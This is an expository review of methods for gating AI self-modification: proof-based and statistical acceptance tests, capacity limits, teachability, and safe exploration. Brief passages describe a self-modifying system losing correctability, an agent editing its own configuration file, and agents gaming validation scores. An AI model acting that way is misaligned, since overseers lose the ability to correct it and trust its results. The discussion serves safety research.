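A fixed checker still rejects good changes that have no proof. A reply in the forum discussion *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* points out that this problem is different from the Löbian obstacle.

Rice's theorem is the best-known result on the limits of checking programs. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, including whether it ever finishes. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

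For example, suppose we had a perfect test for programs that never output a command to delete files. Given any program $P$, we could write a program $Q$ that runs $P$, discards its output and then outputs the delete command. $Q$ passes the test if and only if $P$ never finishes. We could therefore use the test to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

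Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs or restricted classes of them. If every program in a class stops within a million steps and only a thousand inputs matter, a tester can check a program by running it on each input. Schmidhuber similarly argues that Rice's theorem is mostly irrelevant to a typical Gödel machine, because the machine faces only a limited number of events in its limited lifetime. A gate that requires proof also doesn't have to settle every case, because it can reject any program that lacks a proof. But a gate that always gives an answer and never accepts a bad program must reject some good ones, because otherwise it would be the perfect test that Rice's theorem rules out.

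A machine may be unable to prove that a change is beneficial even when it is. Suppose a machine spends half its time on useful tasks and the other half searching for a contradiction in its own axioms, so that it can shut down if it finds one. A proposed rewrite removes the search. The machine's utility is the number of tasks it completes per hour in the long run, which is 50 with the search and 100 without it, but its utility is negative if it misses a contradiction that exists. If the axioms are consistent, the rewrite doubles the machine's utility. To prove this, the machine would have to prove that its own axioms are consistent, which no consistent system can do. It therefore never adopts the rewrite and continues to spend half its time on the search.

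If the machine had a limited lifetime, it would only have to prove that no contradiction would turn up in that time. It could do that by carrying out the whole search first, but this would use up the time that the rewrite was supposed to save. Its designers could add the consistency of the old axioms as a new axiom, and the machine would then accept the rewrite. But it still couldn't prove that the enlarged set of axioms was consistent.

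Engineers often find that a neural network improves when they lower its learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Axioms about arithmetic and computer chips don't imply anything about photographs, so they can't be used to prove in advance that a lower learning rate will help a network recognise photographs. A Gödel machine may use observations in its proofs, but it also needs an axiom that connects the photographs it has seen to those it will see.

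Requiring proof that a change is beneficial biases a system against novelty, because it excludes any change whose benefit depends on facts that the designers didn't write into the axioms. Discoveries are especially likely to depend on such facts. Better automated provers will find more of the proofs that exist, but they won't supply the missing axioms. The requirement doesn't penalise a design for being unfamiliar, and a radical rewrite passes as easily as a small one if both have proofs.

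### Statistical confidence instead of proof

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) connects past results to future ones by assuming that test examples are drawn at random from a fixed source. The system compares each proposed version with the current one on fresh examples and accepts the new version only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough.

Every test has some chance of passing a change that doesn't help, and over many tests these chances add up. The designers therefore set an error budget $\delta$ for the system's whole life. The $k$-th test may use a share $\alpha_k$ of it, whether or not the change passes. Then

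$$P(\text{any accepted change fails to improve the system}) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta.$$

One suitable schedule is $\alpha_k=\delta/(k(k+1))$. With a budget of 5%, the first test may use 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth only 0.045%.

The tests can work like a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 whenever the new version beats the old one on an example, and multiplies it by 0.8 whenever the new version loses. It accepts the change if the stake reaches $1/\alpha_k$. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches this threshold is at most $\alpha_k$. Even with no losses, the first test takes at least 21 wins to pass, and the tenth takes at least 43.

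The tightening schedule makes small improvements hard to accept. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of acceptance for a version that wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%. With at most 512 comparisons per test, the chance is 24% in the first test and under 5% in the tenth. Even the best possible test would give this version at most about a 15% chance in the tenth round.

The paper's one complete run on a real learning task trained an image classifier. The gate accepted a lower learning rate after 25,000 comparisons. Only the new version was right in 3,941 of them, and only the old version in 954. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The gate rejected a second change, which had looked slightly better in development but won 401 comparisons and lost 405.

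In simulations where the largest available gains were small, the system accepted about 0.32 helpful changes per run, against 1.30 for a gate that tested each change separately at the 5% level. But it accepted at least one mistaken change in only 0.15% of runs, compared with about 4% for the gate. Nearly all the mistakes it avoided, though, were changes that neither helped nor harmed, and these might have served as stepping stones.

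A fixed lifetime budget can also stop a system from improving indefinitely. Suppose that, with the evidence available in one test, a good change is at most $C$ times as likely to pass as a worthless one. Its chance of acceptance is then at most $C\alpha_k$, and the expected number of acceptances over the system's lifetime is at most $C\delta$. Wu and colleagues prove that under these conditions the system almost surely stops accepting changes eventually. With 512 comparisons per test, their value of $C$ is $2^{512}$, which is too large for the bound to help predict when that will happen. Designers may be able to avoid the limit by collecting more evidence for later tests.

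### Looser error budgets

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) control the share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. Their gate, TRUST, can use a looser test after each change it accepts. After four acceptances, the same share of the remaining error budget allows an error level five times as high as it would after none. TRUST also tolerates small losses.

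They compared five gates on agents that edited their own prompts, memory and workflow. The table shows averages over two language models and three benchmarks, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination.

| Gate | Final gain, in points | Accepted changes that didn't help | Helpful changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE, which tests each change separately | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
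| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in total. They had only 200 validation examples, compared with 25,000 draws per decision in Wu and colleagues' own run, so the result mostly shows how much evidence a lifetime guarantee needs. *PACE* (2026) reports a similar problem with a stricter variant of its gate, which controlled errors across rounds but sometimes missed the real improvement.

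TRUST rejected about 86% of the helpful changes and still finished slightly ahead of the gate that accepted any change with a higher score. Many of the rejected changes may have been small or overlapped with later ones. The result is encouraging for designers who want a careful gate, but the experiment measured scores on fixed benchmarks, not whether the agents found anything new.

TRUST's formal guarantee is also much weaker than its results. The settings allowed an expected 30% of accepted changes to make the agent worse by ten points or more. A nine-point loss didn't count as an error, so several in a row could ruin an agent without breaking the guarantee. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work on updating medical prediction models identified this kind of gradual decline. Tolerating small losses lets some stepping stones through, but designers then also need to compare the current version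 with much older ones.

A gate cannot supply ideas that the language model never proposes, so *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines statistical gates with several ways to generate and check more attempts from a frozen model. On 52 software tasks, the extra attempts and checks raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, but the choice of model had a larger effect.

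## How far may a self-modifying learner grow and still learn reliably?

The Statistical Gödel Machine spreads one error budget over every test it will ever run, so its tests get harder to pass over time. Designers can avoid this by limiting in advance what the system could become and proving a single guarantee that covers every version it could become. Wang and colleagues take this approach in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, building on the standard theory of when success on examples carries over to new cases.

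### PAC learning and VC dimension

Suppose a learner chooses a predictor $h$ from a family $H$. The true error $R(h)$ is the share of all cases that the predictor gets wrong, and the measured error $\hat R(h)$ is the share it gets wrong in a sample. The family is PAC learnable (short for "probably approximately correct") if some learner can reach any level of accuracy and confidence, given enough examples. For every margin $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there must be a number of examples $m$ after which the chosen predictor $\hat h$ satisfies

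$$R(\hat h)\le \inf_{h\in H}R(h)+\epsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term on the right is the lowest true error available in the family. The same $m$ has to work for every possible source of data, provided the examples are independent draws from that source. PAC learning is therefore a worst-case guarantee.

A family of yes-or-no predictors is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A family shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. For example, predictors that label a number $x$ by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most $d$ have VC dimension $d+1$. For every labeling of $d+1$ distinct points, some such polynomial has the required sign at each point. But if $d+2$ points have alternating labels, the polynomial would have to change sign $d+1$ times, and it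 can do so at most $d$ times.

A family with a low VC dimension can't fit every possible labelling of a large sample. Polynomials of degree 2, for example, can produce only about a million of the $2^{1000}$ possible labellings of 1,000 points, so if one of them fits a sample that large, luck is an unlikely explanation. A family with infinite VC dimension can fit every labelling of at least some sets of points of any size, so a good fit alone doesn't rule out luck.

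### The reachable family

A self-modifying learner can change the family as well as the predictor. Wang and colleagues therefore apply the theory to the reachable family, which contains every predictor that the learner could arrive at under its own rule for accepting changes. If $\mathcal{H}_{\text{reach}}$ is the collection of families it could adopt along the way, the reachable family is their union:

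$$G=\bigcup_{H'\in\mathcal{H}_{\text{reach}}}H'.$$

Two learners that can propose the same edits to themselves can have different reachable families, because a stricter acceptance gate blocks some sequences of edits. The five axes of self-modification affect the reachable family in different ways.

| What the system changes | Example in a coding agent | Effect on learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Adds a store of code templates | Can enlarge the reachable family |
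| Architecture | Adds a planner or a verifier | Matters only through the family it produces |
| Learning algorithm | Switches to a loop of writing, testing and repairing | Changes the search within a family but can't make up for unlimited capacity |
| Computing substrate | Moves to another execution environment | None if both can compute the same things, but too little memory can destroy learnability |
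| Approval of changes | Revises the rule for which edits to try | Filters the changes, so it can keep the family small |

The memory problem can arise even in a simple family. Predictors that label a whole number positive if it is at least $k$ have a VC dimension of only 1. But a learner with eight bits of lasting memory has 256 possible states, so it can't distinguish more than 256 values of $k$.

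The main theorem is that self-modification preserves worst-case learnability if and only if the VC dimension of $G$ is finite.

To prove the "if" part, Wang and colleagues use a standard result about families with bounded VC dimension. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured error of every predictor in the family is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error, where

$$\varepsilon=c\,\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

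and $c$ is a constant. Let $\hat h$ have the lowest measured error and $h^*$ the lowest true error. (If no predictor attains the lowest true error exactly, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) Then

$$R(\hat h)\le\hat R(\hat h)+\varepsilon\le\hat R(h^*)+\varepsilon\le R(h^*)+2\varepsilon.$$

Enough examples make $2\varepsilon$ as small as required. The bound holds for all the predictors at once, so the order in which the learner modified itself doesn't matter.

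For the "only if" part, suppose the VC dimension is infinite and let $m$ be any number of examples. The family shatters some set of $2m$ points. Let each point be equally likely, and label each one by a fair coin flip. The examples reveal at most $m$ labels, and any prediction for the other points is wrong half the time. The learner's expected error is therefore at least a quarter, although some predictor in the family makes no errors. This holds for every $m$, so no number of examples is enough.

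As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, this is a classical theorem applied to a new object. A computer with $B$ bits of storage can hold at most $2^B$ different predictors. Shattering $k$ points takes $2^k$ of them, so the VC dimension is at most $B$. Every real machine therefore meets the theorem's condition, and the practical question is how large $K$ is compared with the amount of data.

The limit can also rise as data arrive. Wang and colleagues allow a cap $K(m)$ that depends on the number of examples $m$, which gives a separate guarantee at each sample size. No single sample size is enough for everything the learner might eventually represent, but an open-ended learner can keep growing as long as it keeps getting more data.

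### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into an acceptance gate with two conditions. Before looking at the validation examples, the designers fix a family $G_K$ with VC dimension at most $K$, which must contain the learner's starting family. They then accept a change only if

$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-(2\varepsilon+\tau)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{\text{new}}\subseteq G_K.$$

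Here $\hat R_V$ is the error on the validation examples, $\varepsilon$ comes from the formula above with the number of validation examples in place of $m$, and $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement the designers want. The margin contains $\varepsilon$ twice because the new version may look better than it is and the old one worse. If both errors are as large as possible, the true error still falls by $\tau$:

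$$R(h_{\text{new}})\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})+\varepsilon\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-\varepsilon-\tau\le R(h_{\text{old}})-\tau.$$

Designers can reuse the same validation examples for any number of changes without weakening this guarantee, which they couldn't do with a fixed lifetime error budget. The guarantee assumes that the system can't rewrite the gate. The final predictor also performs nearly as well as the best one in its final family, if the learner has enough training examples and picks the predictor that fits them best.

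The drawback is a very wide margin. The table uses $K=100$ (polynomials up to degree 99), 95% confidence, $\tau=0.01$ and $c=1$.

| Validation examples | $\varepsilon$ | Required drop in measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.72 | More than 100 percentage points, which is impossible |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 21 points |
| 25,000 | 0.064 | 14 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 3 points |

Setting the constant to 1 is generous. With the constants from one classical version of the bound, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.71 for 10,000 examples, so no change could pass. With a million examples, a change would need a drop of about 20 points to pass.

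### Which improvements does the rule refuse?

With 10,000 validation examples, a learner can change only if its measured error falls by at least 21 percentage points. A learner whose measured error is already below 21% can therefore never change again, and one that starts at 50% can change at most twice. Wang and colleagues bound the number of accepted changes by the total possible fall in true error divided by $\tau$. That bound could be as high as 50 here, but the validation margin stops the process much sooner.

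The Two-Gate rule would reject some large and well-supported improvements. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted a lower learning rate after 25,000 comparisons, with a net gain of 12 points. For that many examples, the Two-Gate rule requires a gain of 14 points, even with a $K$ far too small for a neural network. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its agents on at most 200 SWE-bench tasks, so with $K=100$ the rule would have rejected every change.

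The capacity condition rules out other discoveries entirely. No polynomial of degree 99 can reproduce a right answer that alternates between positive and negative 150 times as $x$ increases. More validation examples reduce the required drop in error but don't enlarge the family. Designers can choose a larger family, but they must then accept a wider margin or collect more data.

Like any rule that requires every change to be an improvement, this one rules out temporary dips in performance, such as the two in the ancestry of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. If version B's error is three points higher than version A's, the rule excludes B, even if one further change to B would bring the error 25 points below A's.

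The guarantee doesn't require designers to delete refused versions, because it covers every candidate in the fixed family, however the system found it. Designers could therefore keep B in an archive, let the system experiment with it in a sandbox, and apply the gate only when a version is about to replace the one in use. This would preserve stepping stones, but it would also mean running versions that nobody has approved.

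A gate can also tolerate small losses. TRUST, the gate with a ten-point tolerance, ended with slightly higher scores than one that accepted any apparent gain. Stepping stones can't explain much of this advantage, because TRUST's agents hardly ever got worse. Gao and colleagues measured the largest fall in test performance during each run, which averaged 0.05 points with TRUST and 4.96 with the simpler gate. More probably, the tolerance helped because it let real improvements pass with less evidence. When Gao and colleagues varied the tolerance, the final gain first rose and then fell or levelled off.

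### Smaller margins from the same data

The Two-Gate margin is wide because it protects against every predictor in the family, including the many that the search will never try. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, count only what the search could have tried. They describe a gate called REUSE, which tells the system proposing changes only whether each one passed. The proposals can then depend on the test examples only through the history of these decisions, and there are far fewer possible histories than predictors.

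If the system submits one candidate at a time and four of the first nine passed, there are 126 possible histories. REUSE assigns each possible test a share of the total error budget $\alpha$. For the $t$-th test after $p$ acceptances, the share is

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}}.$$

With a budget of 5%, the tenth test after four acceptances gets about 0.00000012. The smallest improvement that the gate can reliably detect with $n$ examples is approximately

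$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the share of examples on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. With 10,000 examples and $d=5\%$, this comes to 1.3 points, compared with 21 for the Two-Gate rule. Part of the saving comes from comparing the versions example by example. If they differed on every example, the smallest detectable improvement would be 5.8 points.

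In the main experiment, a small language model proposed settings for a program that classifies forest cover. With 10,000 test examples, REUSE accepted an average of 5.9 changes per run, which together raised accuracy by 7.19 points. The smallest accepted gain was 0.34 points, and every accepted change also improved accuracy on 50,000 separate examples. The Two-Gate rule with $K=100$ would have rejected every one of these changes, and would still have rejected them if a whole run's gains had been submitted as a single change.

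A gate that accepted the highest-scoring candidate reached the same average gain, despite accepting 71 false improvements over 30 runs. The mistakes did almost no harm on this task, and the experiment mainly shows that strict statistical control need not slow progress. The system could only choose among settings for two standard kinds of classifier, so it was far more limited than an agent that rewrites its own code.

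REUSE also becomes stricter with each acceptance. Sun and colleagues prove that a broad class of threshold-based gates must become somewhat stricter as they accept changes, because otherwise a proposer that sees only the decisions can eventually get a worthless change accepted. If changes keep passing at a steady rate, the test data must grow roughly in proportion to the number accepted for the gate to stay equally sensitive, so an endless run would need an unlimited supply of new test data.

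### How well do the assumptions fit?

Wang and colleagues assume all examples are independent draws from one fixed source. If the examples are a system's own artifacts, this assumption rules out open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues define it, because later artifacts, like coin flips, never become harder to predict. The theory is a better fit for a system that keeps improving at a fixed task than for one that invents its own tasks. Wang and colleagues expect the limit on capacity to remain useful when the data change, but say it would need different mathematics.

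The bounds are also far more pessimistic than experience with large neural networks warrants. A network's VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. If the two are equal, a network with 100 million weights needs about a trillion validation examples to reduce the required drop to 3 points. Engineers routinely detect real improvements in such networks with a few thousand examples. Wang and colleagues accept that large networks often generalise well, but argue that a learner may lose whatever made the original version work if it keeps enlarging itself.

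They prove that this can happen, but only for a learner whose utility explicitly rewards extra capacity. A learner that accepts changes only when they improve its fit to a fixed set of $m$ examples would stop adding powers once it fitted them perfectly. A polynomial of degree $m-1$ can always do this if the points are distinct. By then the learner's capacity could equal the number of examples, which is far too much for a useful guarantee, so the concern is reasonable. But the proof doesn't show how often real systems grow this way.

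*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation for why ordinary research does better than the worst case. Engineers have reused the same benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting, and the paper suggests this is because successful methods have short descriptions. In its experiments, AI agents developed models on eight datasets, and another agent compressed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then followed the prompt without access to the validation data. Prompts of 32 tokens largely reproduced the original performance. One recipe for training a language model, with about 30 non-standard choices, still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but not to eight.

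If the validation data can influence a model only through a short message, the guarantee does not depend on the model's size. Bertran and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents learned only whether each submission beat the previous best. With 50 submissions and 5,000 validation examples, the measured error of the first accepted model is within 2.4 points of the true error, and that of the seventh is within 4.7. These agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores. The guarantee for short prompts is weaker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt allows an error of about 20 points, because the calculation treats meaningless strings as just as likely as sensible ones.

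This favourable pattern did not hold when agents had direct access to the validation data and instructions to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. The length of a description also depends on what the reader already knows. A prompt can name a familiar training method in one or two tokens but must explain a new one at length. Judging a system by description length therefore favours familiar ideas, and new ones need more evidence to justify the same confidence.

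The third difficulty is measuring capacity when a system has many editable parts. Limiting the capacity of each version doesn't limit the capacity of all the reachable versions together. A version that contains only one fixed predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but if the system can replace it with any other predictor, the reachable family contains every predictor. Separate limits on a system's tools, memory and planner may also fail, because the parts can do more together than any of them can alone.

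A cap on the total length of the editable code limits the VC dimension of the whole system, however its parts interact. There are fewer than $2^{80{,}001}$ programs of up to 10 kilobytes, so their VC dimension is at most 80,000. A language model that the system can call adds nothing to this number if its weights stay fixed and its developers never used the validation data. But with $c=1$, bringing the required drop down to 3 points would take about 800 million validation examples, even for programs this small. Limits that are easy to verify tend to be too loose to be useful, and Wang and colleagues treat the design of better ones as an open problem.

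### Safety as staying correctable

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) have since applied their framework more directly to safety in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They argue that good behaviour in today's tests is not enough for a system that can change how it learns. The system must also remain teachable, meaning that people can still correct it with new evidence, rules or goals after any permitted series of self-modifications.

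A system can lose the ability to learn from corrections without resisting anyone. It may remove a concept such as consent from its internal representations because the concept doesn't help its score, which leaves later corrections about consent with no representation to act on. It may also give corrections less weight than task rewards. If each of ten edits halves that weight, a thousand corrections at the end have about as much influence as one had at the start. Or its acceptance gate may start to reject any change that would make it easier to correct. In all three cases, the system can still pass its usual tests.

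Too much capacity can also weaken corrections. A learner with a VC dimension of 1,000 may be able to fit 50 corrections as 50 separate exceptions, without changing its behaviour anywhere else. Preventing this is a second reason to cap capacity, but the cap can be too tight. A learner that can't represent a concept can't learn a correction that depends on it, so designers who fix the family in advance have to guess which concepts future corrections will need.

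Wang and colleagues propose testing teachability directly by giving a copy of the system a fixed set of corrections and measuring whether its behaviour also changes in new cases. A gate could reject any edit that pushes the result below a set minimum. Designers could also reserve part of the model for corrections and prevent ordinary training from using it. They concede that this may reduce performance and compare the trade-off to keeping a safe braking distance.

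The paper's own experiment provides little support for the theory. It compared a small classifier that stopped training at a set limit with one that continued well past it. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After identical corrections, accuracy on related cases rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second, a difference much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.39 and 0.33. Neither classifier modified itself. The paper cites better evidence from *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by Dohare and colleagues (2024), which found that deep networks can gradually lose their ability to learn from new experience. This shows that the problem occurs in ordinary training, but not that self-improving agents will make it worse.

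Requiring a system to stay teachable conflicts less with discovery than fixing a limit on its capacity, because a system that keeps producing new things also has to keep learning from them. But a system that readily accepts correction may also be easy to corrupt. For example, the OpenClaw agent that added instructions to its own configuration file was highly responsive to new instructions. A test of teachability therefore also has to check whose corrections the system accepts.

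## Can exploration be confined to safe regions?

Capping a system's capacity limits its complexity, but a very short program can still wipe a disk. Designers who want to prevent particular harms have to restrict where the search goes. Ecoffet and colleagues call one version of this problem selective discovery, which means finding good candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. The most rigorous methods come from settings much simpler than self-improving AI, where each candidate is a few numbers and similar numbers give similar results.

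### Growing a set of known safe points

Doctors who use electrical stimulation to treat a spinal cord injury can't try settings at random, because some would hurt the patient. They can start from a setting they know is safe and move to similar ones. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes SafeOpt as the first of a family of similar methods and notes that SafeOpt allows no unsafe trials.

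SafeOpt looks for the setting $x$ with the highest score $f(x)$, but must never test one that scores below a threshold $h$. It predicts scores with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. After each noisy measurement, the Gaussian process gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting, including those that nobody has tried. The bottom of this range is the lower bound $\ell_t(x)$. SafeOpt also needs a limit $L$ on how fast the score can change with distance. It adds a new setting $x'$ to its safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies

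$$\ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two. In words, the score at $x'$ must clear the threshold even if the score at $x$ is as low as the lower bound and falls as fast as possible on the way.

At each step, SafeOpt selects from the safe settings that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the safe set. It tests the one whose value is most uncertain. It therefore sometimes tests mediocre settings near the edge of the safe set, and these tests can expand the set to include better ones.

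Sui and colleagues tried SafeOpt on 100 random functions over a 50-by-50 grid, with 100 starting points for each function and 100 tests per run. A simpler safe method, which always tested the most promising setting in its safe set, did worse on average. It sometimes got stuck because it skipped low-scoring settings at the edge of that set. A method with no safety rule found better settings than any safe search could have reached, but it also tested some unsafe ones. The researchers drew the functions from the kind of distribution that SafeOpt assumes, so a poor model is unlikely to explain this difference, which is mostly due to the safety rule.

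They also tested the methods on film ratings, where an "unsafe" recommendation was a film the user rated below the average. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt began with *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which were safe. The unrestricted method recommended a wider variety of films, and its fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe. But all the methods soon found films as good as the best that could be reached safely, so here the restriction reduced variety more than quality.

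The original version of the method defines "unsafe" as scoring badly, which would rule out many of the stepping stones in earlier experiments. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to safety limits that are separate from the score, so a search can test a candidate that scores badly but is harmless.

### The best point beyond an unsafe gap

Suppose a dial has 13 settings, and any setting that scores below 0 damages the machine. The operators know that setting 1 is safe and that the score changes by at most 1 between neighbouring settings. Their measurements are exact. The true scores, which they don't know, are as follows.

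| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Setting 1 scores 2, so everything within two steps must be safe, which adds settings 0, 2 and 3 to the safe set. Setting 2 scores 3, which adds 4 and 5. Measuring 3, 4 and 5 adds no more settings, because setting 5 scores 0 and setting 6 could score either 1 or −1. The search stops with a best score of 3, although setting 12 would have scored 5.

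A cleverer algorithm couldn't do better with the same information. Two machines could give identical measurements from 0 to 5 even if setting 6 is safe on one and unsafe on the other, so an algorithm that must be certain has to stop on both. The measurements also don't show whether it has missed anything. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting it can reach safely, not with the best overall.

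The result depends heavily on what the operators knew at the start. If they had also known that setting 9 was safe, its score of 2 would have let the algorithm class settings 7 to 11 as safe, and the search would soon have reached 12. A second dial might also have offered a way around the gap. If they had assumed that the score could change by up to 2 per step, the search would have stopped at setting 4, even though 5 is safe. If they had assumed a limit of 0.5, the algorithm would have classed settings 6, 7 and 8 as safe after measuring setting 2. It might then have damaged the machine at 6, but it could also have found the best setting.

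*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) avoids choosing $L$ by using only the Gaussian process to predict which settings are safe. The method still depends on an assumption about smoothness, but that assumption is now built into the model. A model that includes suitable knowledge, such as that the scores repeat at regular intervals, could even identify a safe setting on the far side of a gap.

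Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt stays safe and gets close to the best reachable setting with any chosen probability below 1. But for a 5% chance of failure, the proof requires a margin of error of over 360 standard deviations at the hundredth test, even when its measure of the function's complexity is only 1. A search that has to make progress within a hundred noisy tests needs much narrower margins, which the proof doesn't cover.

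A robot can also be unharmed but stuck, for example at the bottom of a slope it can't climb. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore counts a place as safe only if the robot can also get there and back safely. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this to environments where the same action can have different results. An agent that rewrites itself has an equivalent way back if it can restore an earlier version.

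These methods work only if distance is a good guide to risk. It often is for voltages, but changing one character of a command can turn "delete the temporary files" into "delete all files". Two programs can also differ in every line and behave identically. If designers measured distance between programs by their text, $L$ would have to be so large that the safe set would hardly grow. They need a description of behaviour in which similar behaviours are reliably similar in harm, and nobody has one for general-purpose agents.

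### Minimal criteria

A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail test that doesn't need a measure of distance. Every candidate must meet it to reproduce, and exceeding it earns no extra reward. For life on Earth, the criterion is to survive long enough to make a copy of oneself. Lehman and Stanley proposed adding such a rule to novelty search in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). For example, in a maze without outer walls, the rule can require a robot to stay inside the maze.

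In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) tested how strict the minimal criterion should be. They used Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures that move around and try to plant themselves. A creature reproduced only if its colours matched the ground where it planted itself. They varied how close the match had to be and ran each simulation for 350,000 reproductions. They sorted the creatures' colours into 216 possible combinations and counted how many appeared during a run.

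| Required match | Runs | Average number of colour combinations, out of 216 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 |
| 75% | 10 | 216 |
| No requirement | 10 | 216 |

The results in the last row overstate how well that condition worked. When every creature reproduced regardless of what it did, the population gradually lost the ability to plant itself, and the world stopped changing in all ten runs. The 75% requirement produced just as many colours and the widest range of behaviour. A weak requirement can therefore support open-endedness better than no requirement, although the number of colours doesn't measure whether anything useful appeared.

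The share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled in all the runs with a requirement, even when the requirement was so strict that little else changed. Designers therefore can't use a gate's pass rate to judge how much it restricts a search, because a high rate may only mean that the population has settled close to what already passes.

The matching rule stayed the same throughout each run, but its effects changed because each creature that planted itself became part of the ground and gave later creatures new colours to match. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, used this more deliberately by evolving mazes and robots together. Each robot had to solve at least one maze, and each maze had to be solvable by at least one robot. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful routes.

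The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a minimal criterion for entry to its archive. A new agent only has to run and be able to edit code, though high scorers are then more likely to become parents. A safety rule can take the same form, for example that no version may contact an outside server. Such a rule leaves a lot of room for discovery because it excludes so little, but it doesn't protect against harms that its designers didn't think of. Someone also usually has to run a candidate to find out whether it passes, so the rule doesn't prevent harm during the test.

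### Keeping unacceptable variants as stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley's 2010 method gives every unacceptable variant a novelty score of zero. In *Constrained Novelty Search*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015) note that the method beat plain novelty search in mazes without outer walls, but they expected it to struggle with harder constraints. If no variant is acceptable at the start, they all score zero and the search is random. If the acceptable variants form separate regions, the search may never leave the one where it began, much as SafeOpt can't cross a gap between safe regions.

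One alternative keeps acceptable and unacceptable variants in two populations that breed separately. Each child joins the population it qualifies for, even if its parents belonged to the other. The search rewards novelty among the acceptable variants. Among the unacceptable ones, one version of the method rewards getting closer to being acceptable, while another rewards novelty.

Liapis and colleagues tested this on maps for strategy games. A map was playable if every base had a clear path to every other base and to all the resources. The largest maps had 256 tiles, and only about ten in a million random maps of that size were playable. Each run evolved 100 maps for 100 generations, mostly by combining parts of two parent maps.

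| Method | Runs that found a playable map | Average share of tiles that differed between the final playable maps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain novelty search | 34 of 50 | Too few maps to compare |
| Minimal criterion | 7 of 50 | 18% |
| Two populations, failures rewarded for getting closer to passing | 50 of 50 | 36% |
| Two populations, novelty rewarded in both | 30 of 50 | 29% |

An agent that rewrites itself usually starts from a version that works, so a fairer comparison gives every method one playable map at the start. The final maps then differed in 27% of their tiles with the minimal criterion and in 43% when the search rewarded novelty among both playable and unplayable maps, which it kept in separate populations. Keeping unplayable maps in the search made the playable ones more varied, although only playable maps counted as results.

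The advantage disappeared when the program made each new map by changing 5% to 20% of a single parent's tiles. All the methods then found a playable map in every run, and the two-population methods and the minimal criterion ended with about the same variety, 52% to 54%. Larger changes may have let the search move between separate groups of playable maps without passing through unplayable ones. How much a system loses by discarding unacceptable variants therefore depends on how it generates new variants.

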